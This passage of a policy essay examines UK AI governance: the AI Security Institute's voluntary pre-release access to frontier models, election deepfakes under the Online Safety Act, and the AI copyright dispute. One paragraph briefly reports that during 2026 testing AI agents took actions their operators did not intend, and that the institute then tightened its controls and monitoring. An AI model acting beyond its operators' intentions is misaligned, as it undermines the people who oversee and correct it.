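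Five days after Bhatti's statement, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by Clark's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the reported difficulties as "a major concern" if accurate. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the reason. This was sensible, because bad publicity is one of the few penalties available in a voluntary system. Labour ministers have instead kept to Donelan's line. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3. The government replied that it "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

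### After Seoul

The institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and more than 30 by October 2025, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament. The partnerships Bhatti had announced also produced some results. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported that by November 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model and, with Singapore, led an exercise across the new network.

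More companies had signed the safety commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025, so some signatories had missed the deadline. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds from the governments, and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration.

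On 14 February 2025, days after that summit, Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its testing for weapons and cyberattacks continued, but the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been among its original testing priorities, so its remit was now narrower than the one Bhatti had described to MPs.

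The institute's legal position has hardly changed. In October 2024 the government said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Parallel Parliament. That would give it a basis in an act of Parliament, but not necessarily the power to demand models. The following month the science minister told senior lawmakers that testing might still remain voluntary (Hersey, 2024, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). When an MP asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That policy is reasonable for a recruitment tool, but it does not help the institute get access to a frontier model before release.

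Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that the institute's access to models before deployment was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to change its design (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, The Star reported, and released its findings within six days of the model's announcement.

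Sandle reported Narayan's statement to Reuters that by August the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. This is a better result for the voluntary approach than its critics expected in May 2024, but the access depends on the companies' continued goodwill and doesn't cover Chinese developers.

Over the summer of 2026, the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that, during testing or development, AI agents had taken actions their operators did not intend. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the institute had deliberately given those in its tests access to the internet. According to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence update*, the institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. He said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented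 the incidents. The institute has since been tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

Narayan (2026) writes in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. The AI Security Institute says it has put over £15 million into research grants. Narayan's September statement announced £115 million for programmes on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving agents, but no new budget for the institute.

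Ministers have become more open to legislation since the incidents. In October 2026 Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes both remarks. The second is close to what the companies promised in Seoul, which the institute still has no power to enforce.

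## Election deepfakes and copyright

Bhatti also relied on companies' goodwill in two disputes that had little to do with frontier models. MPs feared that deepfakes, faked recordings and images of real people, would distort the coming general election, and the government asked social media platforms to deal with them. Writers, musicians and publishers objected that AI developers were training models on their work without paying for it. The government asked developers and copyright owners to negotiate a code of practice.

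### The fake recording of Sadiq Khan

Shortly before Armistice Day in 2023, a fake audio clip spread online in which Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, seemed to belittle the commemorations and put a pro-Palestinian march ahead of them. The Metropolitan Police examined the clip and found no criminal offence.

When an MP raised the recording on 15 November, Bhatti said he shared her concern and mentioned another fake, of the Leader of the Opposition. Another MP pointed out that Meta had banned generative AI from political adverts and asked why a private company was doing more than ministers. According to Parallel Parliament, Bhatti answered that DSIT would work with platforms to remove deepfakes that breached their terms of service. A Conservative colleague asked whether the Electoral Commission had all the powers it needed. Bhatti expressed confidence in the government's election teams and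 offered a meeting, but said nothing about the Commission's powers. The Commission mainly regulates campaign money and has no remit over whether campaign claims are true.

His answer about terms of service left the main decision to the platforms. If a fake was legal and a platform's rules allowed it, the government could not get it taken down.

### What the Online Safety Act covered

Bhatti's main legal answer to deepfakes was the Online Safety Act, which Parliament had passed a few weeks before his appointment. The Act regulates social media and search companies and treats AI-generated content much like content made by people. This is useful because a platform doesn't have to establish how someone made a clip before acting on it. Bhatti told MPs that the Act covered AI material that users share, AI-generated search results and AI pornography, and that it made sharing intimate deepfakes a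 crime.

But the Act has no category for political deepfakes. A platform's duty to remove content that adults see depends mostly on whether the content is illegal. Two offences were relevant to elections. Foreign interference covers certain deceptive conduct on behalf of a foreign state. The false communications offence covers messages that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause real psychological or physical harm to the people likely to see them.

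Suppose a voter in Leeds fakes a recording of a local candidate promising to abolish pensioners' bus passes and posts it a week before polling day. No foreign state is involved, so the foreign interference offence does not apply. The false communications offence probably does not apply either, because the voter wants to change votes, not to harm listeners. Electoral law bans false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but that may not cover a made-up policy. The platform could decide under its own rules whether to remove the clip.

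The Act's timetable was also a problem. The new offences applied to individuals from 31 January 2024, but the platforms' duties on illegal content did not take effect until March 2025 because they depended on codes of practice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. At the general election of 4 July 2024, Ofcom therefore could not use the Act to make a platform remove even a deepfake from a hostile state.

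Bhatti's written answers that spring were accurate on this point but easy to misread, because they didn't say when companies would have to act. On 8 March, he replied to a question about AI content farms that the Act "will force companies to take action" against illegal material, including state-linked disinformation (Parallel Parliament). On 17 May, he told another MP that companies would have a legal duty to reduce their users' exposure to such interference, including deepfakes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2024). Sunak called the election five days after the second answer, and the duty came into force eight months after the vote.

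### Relying on the platforms

Until then, the government had to coordinate its own response and persuade the companies. Bhatti sat on the Defending Democracy Taskforce, chaired by the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, and set up in 2022 to protect elections and politicians from interference. DSIT also ran the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT), formerly the Counter-Disinformation Unit. Bhatti wrote in March that the team worked on threats from foreign states, deepfakes that imitated elected leaders to interfere with elections, and bots that spread disinformation. The team could not order platforms to remove anything, and in May Bhatti described its work with them as encouraging them to adopt suitable policies and enforce them consistently.

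There is good reason for that restraint, because a government unit that could take down political material during an election might use the power against its opponents. But the restraint made the platforms' cooperation essential, as Bhatti acknowledged in a February 2024 interview for PoliticsHome's *Government Pressures Social Media Giants To Tackle Misinformation Ahead Of General Election*. Donelan had met Google, Meta, X, TikTok and Snapchat the previous October about antisemitism, violent content and misinformation after the Hamas attack on Israel. Bhatti said he was "not afraid to reconvene them" with an election approaching, and PoliticsHome understood that officials had already begun to do so. A government source said that every platform was taking some measures but that their approaches differed markedly.

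Bhatti thought companies could "do the right thing" without waiting for the Online Safety Act. He was confident the government could devise a mechanism to reduce the risk, but he did not describe one. He said he had been quite optimistic when Elon Musk took over X, and credited Musk with raising important points about fake accounts. The European Union had warned the previous autumn that X was the biggest source of disinformation. A voluntary system is least effective with platforms least inclined to cooperate, and Bhatti did not say what he would do if one refused.

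Later that month he told APPG AI that he believed misinformation and disinformation posed a greater threat than the general challenges of more advanced language models. He connected the problem to his own experience as a British Muslim MP who had received a great deal of online abuse after a vote on a ceasefire in Gaza. His ranking was not a standard government line, so it probably reflects his own opinion. It fits poorly with the policy he was defending, because DSIT had sketched possible binding measures for the most capable models but planned to rely on meetings with companies to address election misinformation before the Act took effect.

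Dean Russell, a Conservative MP, asked at the same meeting who would be liable if someone used a company's AI tool to influence an election. Bhatti's printed reply covers fraud, child exploitation and the Home Secretary's talks with the Americans, but not liability.

In May an MP asked DSIT to commission a report on AI's potential impact on democracy and elections. Bhatti neither agreed nor refused. He acknowledged that AI-driven interference had already happened in other countries and pointed to the taskforce, according to Parallel Parliament's *Subversion* (2024). Six days later, in the debate on the Seoul summit, he told the Commons he was "confident that we are prepared" but could not go into specifics about hostile actors. Some secrecy was reasonable, since details could help those actors. But a general report on how AI affects elections could have left those details out, and it would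 still have helped MPs judge whether his confidence was justified.

### What happened in the 2024 elections

In January 2025, Stockwell told a Commons committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that the institute's research had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated misinformation meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. The main reasons he gave were that there was little of it compared with ordinary falsehoods from politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

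For the British election, Stockwell's team monitored published accounts of how people were using AI. This is a reasonable way to find out what sort of material was circulating, but it will miss fakes in private messages that no journalist or researcher noticed. It also cannot measure persuasion. To do that, researchers would have to compare similar voters who had and had not seen a fake. The finding therefore makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one, for instance in a close local contest. Stockwell thought local elections were more exposed because fewer fact-checkers watch them.

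The team did find other harms. Networks linked to the Russian government used xenophobic AI images on Facebook pages aimed at British voters. Domestic users made deepfakes of politicians to mock them and derail discussions, and others made pornographic fakes of female politicians, some of whom said they felt sick and distressed. One candidate received abuse after an edited profile picture led people to believe, wrongly, that he did not exist. Stockwell said exaggerated talk about AI had created the conditions for that rumour, which is a fair warning to ministers as well as campaigners. AI also had some good uses, such as helping fact-checkers sort politicians' claims and decide which to check first.

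These results only partly support Bhatti. The election passed without a disaster, but Stockwell attributed this to the nature of the material and its audience, and his evidence does not show that the taskforce or the platforms prevented one. The domestic fakes also exposed a gap, because the Act's foreign interference offence and much of NSOIT's work concerned foreign states. Bhatti's ranking of misinformation as a threat is better supported if he meant misinformation in general, since Stockwell found far more ordinary misinformation than AI misinformation.

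Stockwell thought it unclear whether electoral law covered AI threats, and whether Ofcom and the Electoral Commission had the powers and resources to deal with serious ones. He wanted DSIT's Central AI Risk Function to work with both regulators to look for gaps in their powers. Bhatti had left a similar question unanswered in November 2023.

### Deepfakes since 2024

As parties prepared for the May 2026 elections, campaigners worried more about the volume of fakes than about a single decisive one. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* cites research by the nonprofit Reset Tech, which found more than 150 YouTube channels promoting anti-Labour narratives and false claims about politicians. The channels published over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. Stockwell's point about low volume is now harder to rely on, although views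 are a poor measure of influence and many may have come from outside Britain.

In October 2025 a deepfake showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he had joined Reform UK. Freeman said that Meta did not regard it as a breach of its rules. Bhatti had relied on terms of service, which could not deal with a case like this. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP on the science and technology committee, said the Online Safety Act "doesn't cover elections" and that Ofcom had not made the issue a priority. Her claim about the Act was too broad, since it does cover foreign interference, but it was correct for a fake like the one of Freeman if no foreign state was behind it.

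In March 2026 the government promised a summer consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice) and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. Britain had no legal requirement to label such content at the time. In mid-October a Commons committee was still asking when the consultation would begin.

### Whether developers need permission

Developers train a model by copying text, images or music, often from the web, converting the material into numbers and adjusting the model until it can predict that material well. Under British law, copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The exceptions most relevant to AI cover certain temporary copies and data mining for non-commercial research, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company that downloaded a novelist's books to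 a server in London to train a commercial model would therefore generally need a licence.

If the server were in Virginia, American law would apply instead. Developers there argue that training is "fair use", a defence that US courts are considering in dozens of cases. The large AI companies told the government that they train their foundation models outside Britain, usually in the United States. A British novelist may therefore have little chance of using her strong rights at home against the companies most likely to have copied her books. She may not even know they copied them, because developers do not have to publish which works they used.

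### The failed code

The Sunak government first tried to settle the matter by negotiation. In 2023 the Intellectual Property Office, which is responsible for copyright policy, brought AI developers and copyright owners together to draft a voluntary code. In its white paper response of February 2024, the government announced that the two groups would not be able to agree on one.

That February, Russell passed on the worries of film-makers and newspapers. Bhatti, answering on a subject in Camrose's portfolio, told him that the group had discussed such concerns thoroughly but had not reached a consensus. According to APPG AI, he said DSIT was working with the culture department on a way forward and expected to update the public soon. He did not say what each side had refused, or whether ministers would now impose a solution.

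The code failed because copyright owners had little to bargain with in the absence of a credible threat of legislation. A licence costs a developer money, and a developer that can train its models in America loses little by walking away from talks in London. A social media company, by contrast, has some reason to remove a notorious fake, because it can embarrass the platform and costs little to take down.

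Chris Bryant, Labour's shadow minister for the creative industries, raised the collapse in the Seoul summit debate on 23 May 2024. He reminded Bhatti that the government had originally been willing to consider legislation, and asked what the plan was now. Bhatti said that work with the creative industries continued and that the government would not avoid difficult problems. When Kirsty Blackman of the SNP asked what he was doing to protect copyright, he accepted that the issue was central to trust in AI but said he would not make "a commitment at the Dispatch Box today" (Streetguide). Ministers speak from the dispatch box, and a promise made there binds the government politically. A junior minister without the copyright brief could hardly have announced a new policy the day after the Prime Minister called an election, but Bhatti had been expecting an update since February and still had nothing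 to report.

### Bhatti's question in opposition

After taking office, Labour made its own proposal in December 2024. Developers could train on copyright works unless the owners opted out by reserving their rights, and would have to be more open about their sources. In UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024), the government argued that legal uncertainty was holding back both the AI and creative industries. Most creative organisations objected that the opt-out would put the burden on them. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that 3% of respondents supported the proposal. Many replies used campaigners' templates, so the figure does not measure public opinion. Few technology companies liked the proposal either, and some thought it stricter than the rules in competing countries.

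The dispute spread to a separate bill on data. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have made AI companies disclose which copyright works they had used in training. The amendments would also have given the Information Commissioner's Office powers to enforce this, according to BCLP's *AI and Copyright* (2025). The Lords repeatedly voted for disclosure duties, and the Commons kept removing them.

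Bhatti, by then a shadow culture minister, questioned Bryant, now in government, on 22 May 2025, the day of one of these Commons votes. Bhatti said that artists, writers and others were "fighting for their professional lives" as AI companies used their intellectual property, and asked why the government would not "put an end to the AI copyright issue" by backing the Lords. Bryant replied that he wanted creators to be able to protect their work and AI companies to pay for it. He added that the Conservatives were "all over the shop", saying they had at different times allowed a free vote and voted on both sides (Parallel Parliament).

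Bhatti overstated what the amendments would do. Disclosure would have helped the novelist learn that a company had used her books, but it would not have decided whether the company needed her permission for copying done in America. Bryant did not explain why creators should have to wait for the information. He told MPs in June that under the government's bill "not a single word of copyright law will have changed", according to Westminster Brief. This was correct, but the Lords were asking for a way to discover infringements of existing law.

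In 2024 Bhatti spoke for the technology department and had to keep to a policy that was still under negotiation. A year later he was his party's spokesman on culture, and supporting artists was part of the job. It is less clear whether his opinion changed. As a minister he had never opposed a disclosure duty on the record, and in the white paper response he defended, the government had promised to explore greater transparency about training data. He could have supported both positions honestly, on the grounds that voluntary talks had failed and fifteen months had passed without a replacement.

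As a minister in February 2024, Bhatti warned that binding measures on AI could derail innovation. In May 2025, now in opposition, he asked for a binding measure without mentioning that risk. The simplest explanation is that he followed his brief both times. Bryant, who had asked in opposition whether ministers would legislate on copyright, asked Parliament to wait once he was in government.

That afternoon the Commons rejected the Lords' amendment by 195 votes to 124, according to Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 206* (2025). Opposition to the government grew in June, when 185 MPs voted against it on the 3rd and 189 on the 10th. TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) compares the last vote to others in which the opposition turned out in large numbers with few rebels. By then the Conservatives no longer seemed undecided, as they may have been in May.

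### The law in late 2026

The Lords gave way on 11 June 2025. The final act omitted Kidron's disclosure duty, but in return the government accepted a legal obligation to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months (Hogan Lovells, *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*, 2025).

Both documents appeared on 18 March 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, dropped the opt-out as the government's preferred policy without replacing it, according to UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). She promised a review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on transparency, and a working group for independent creators. The government would not change copyright law until it was confident reform would work. In its report, it admitted that it had limited evidence on how copyright affects AI development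 in Britain and could not be sure a looser law would attract much investment.

That caution is defensible for a new copyright exception, which might cost creators income and be hard to reverse. It is less convincing for a disclosure duty, because the EU already has transparency rules for training data and developers that sell there have to do some of this work anyway. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a duty to disclose training works in enough detail for creators to enforce their rights. In August 2026 the government replied that it was still considering what information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

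The courts have settled only part of the copyright question. In 2025 the High Court ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy in Britain, but only if it contained a copy of a protected work, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. Getty's case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal cannot resolve every question about AI and copyright in the UK, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

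For now, commercial developers who copy protected works in Britain generally need permission, while those who copy them abroad are mostly subject to foreign law. British law does not specifically require either group to disclose what it used. It is also unclear who in government is responsible. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister on 13 October 2026 to ask which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. She also asked in the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), when the review of creators' controls would appear.
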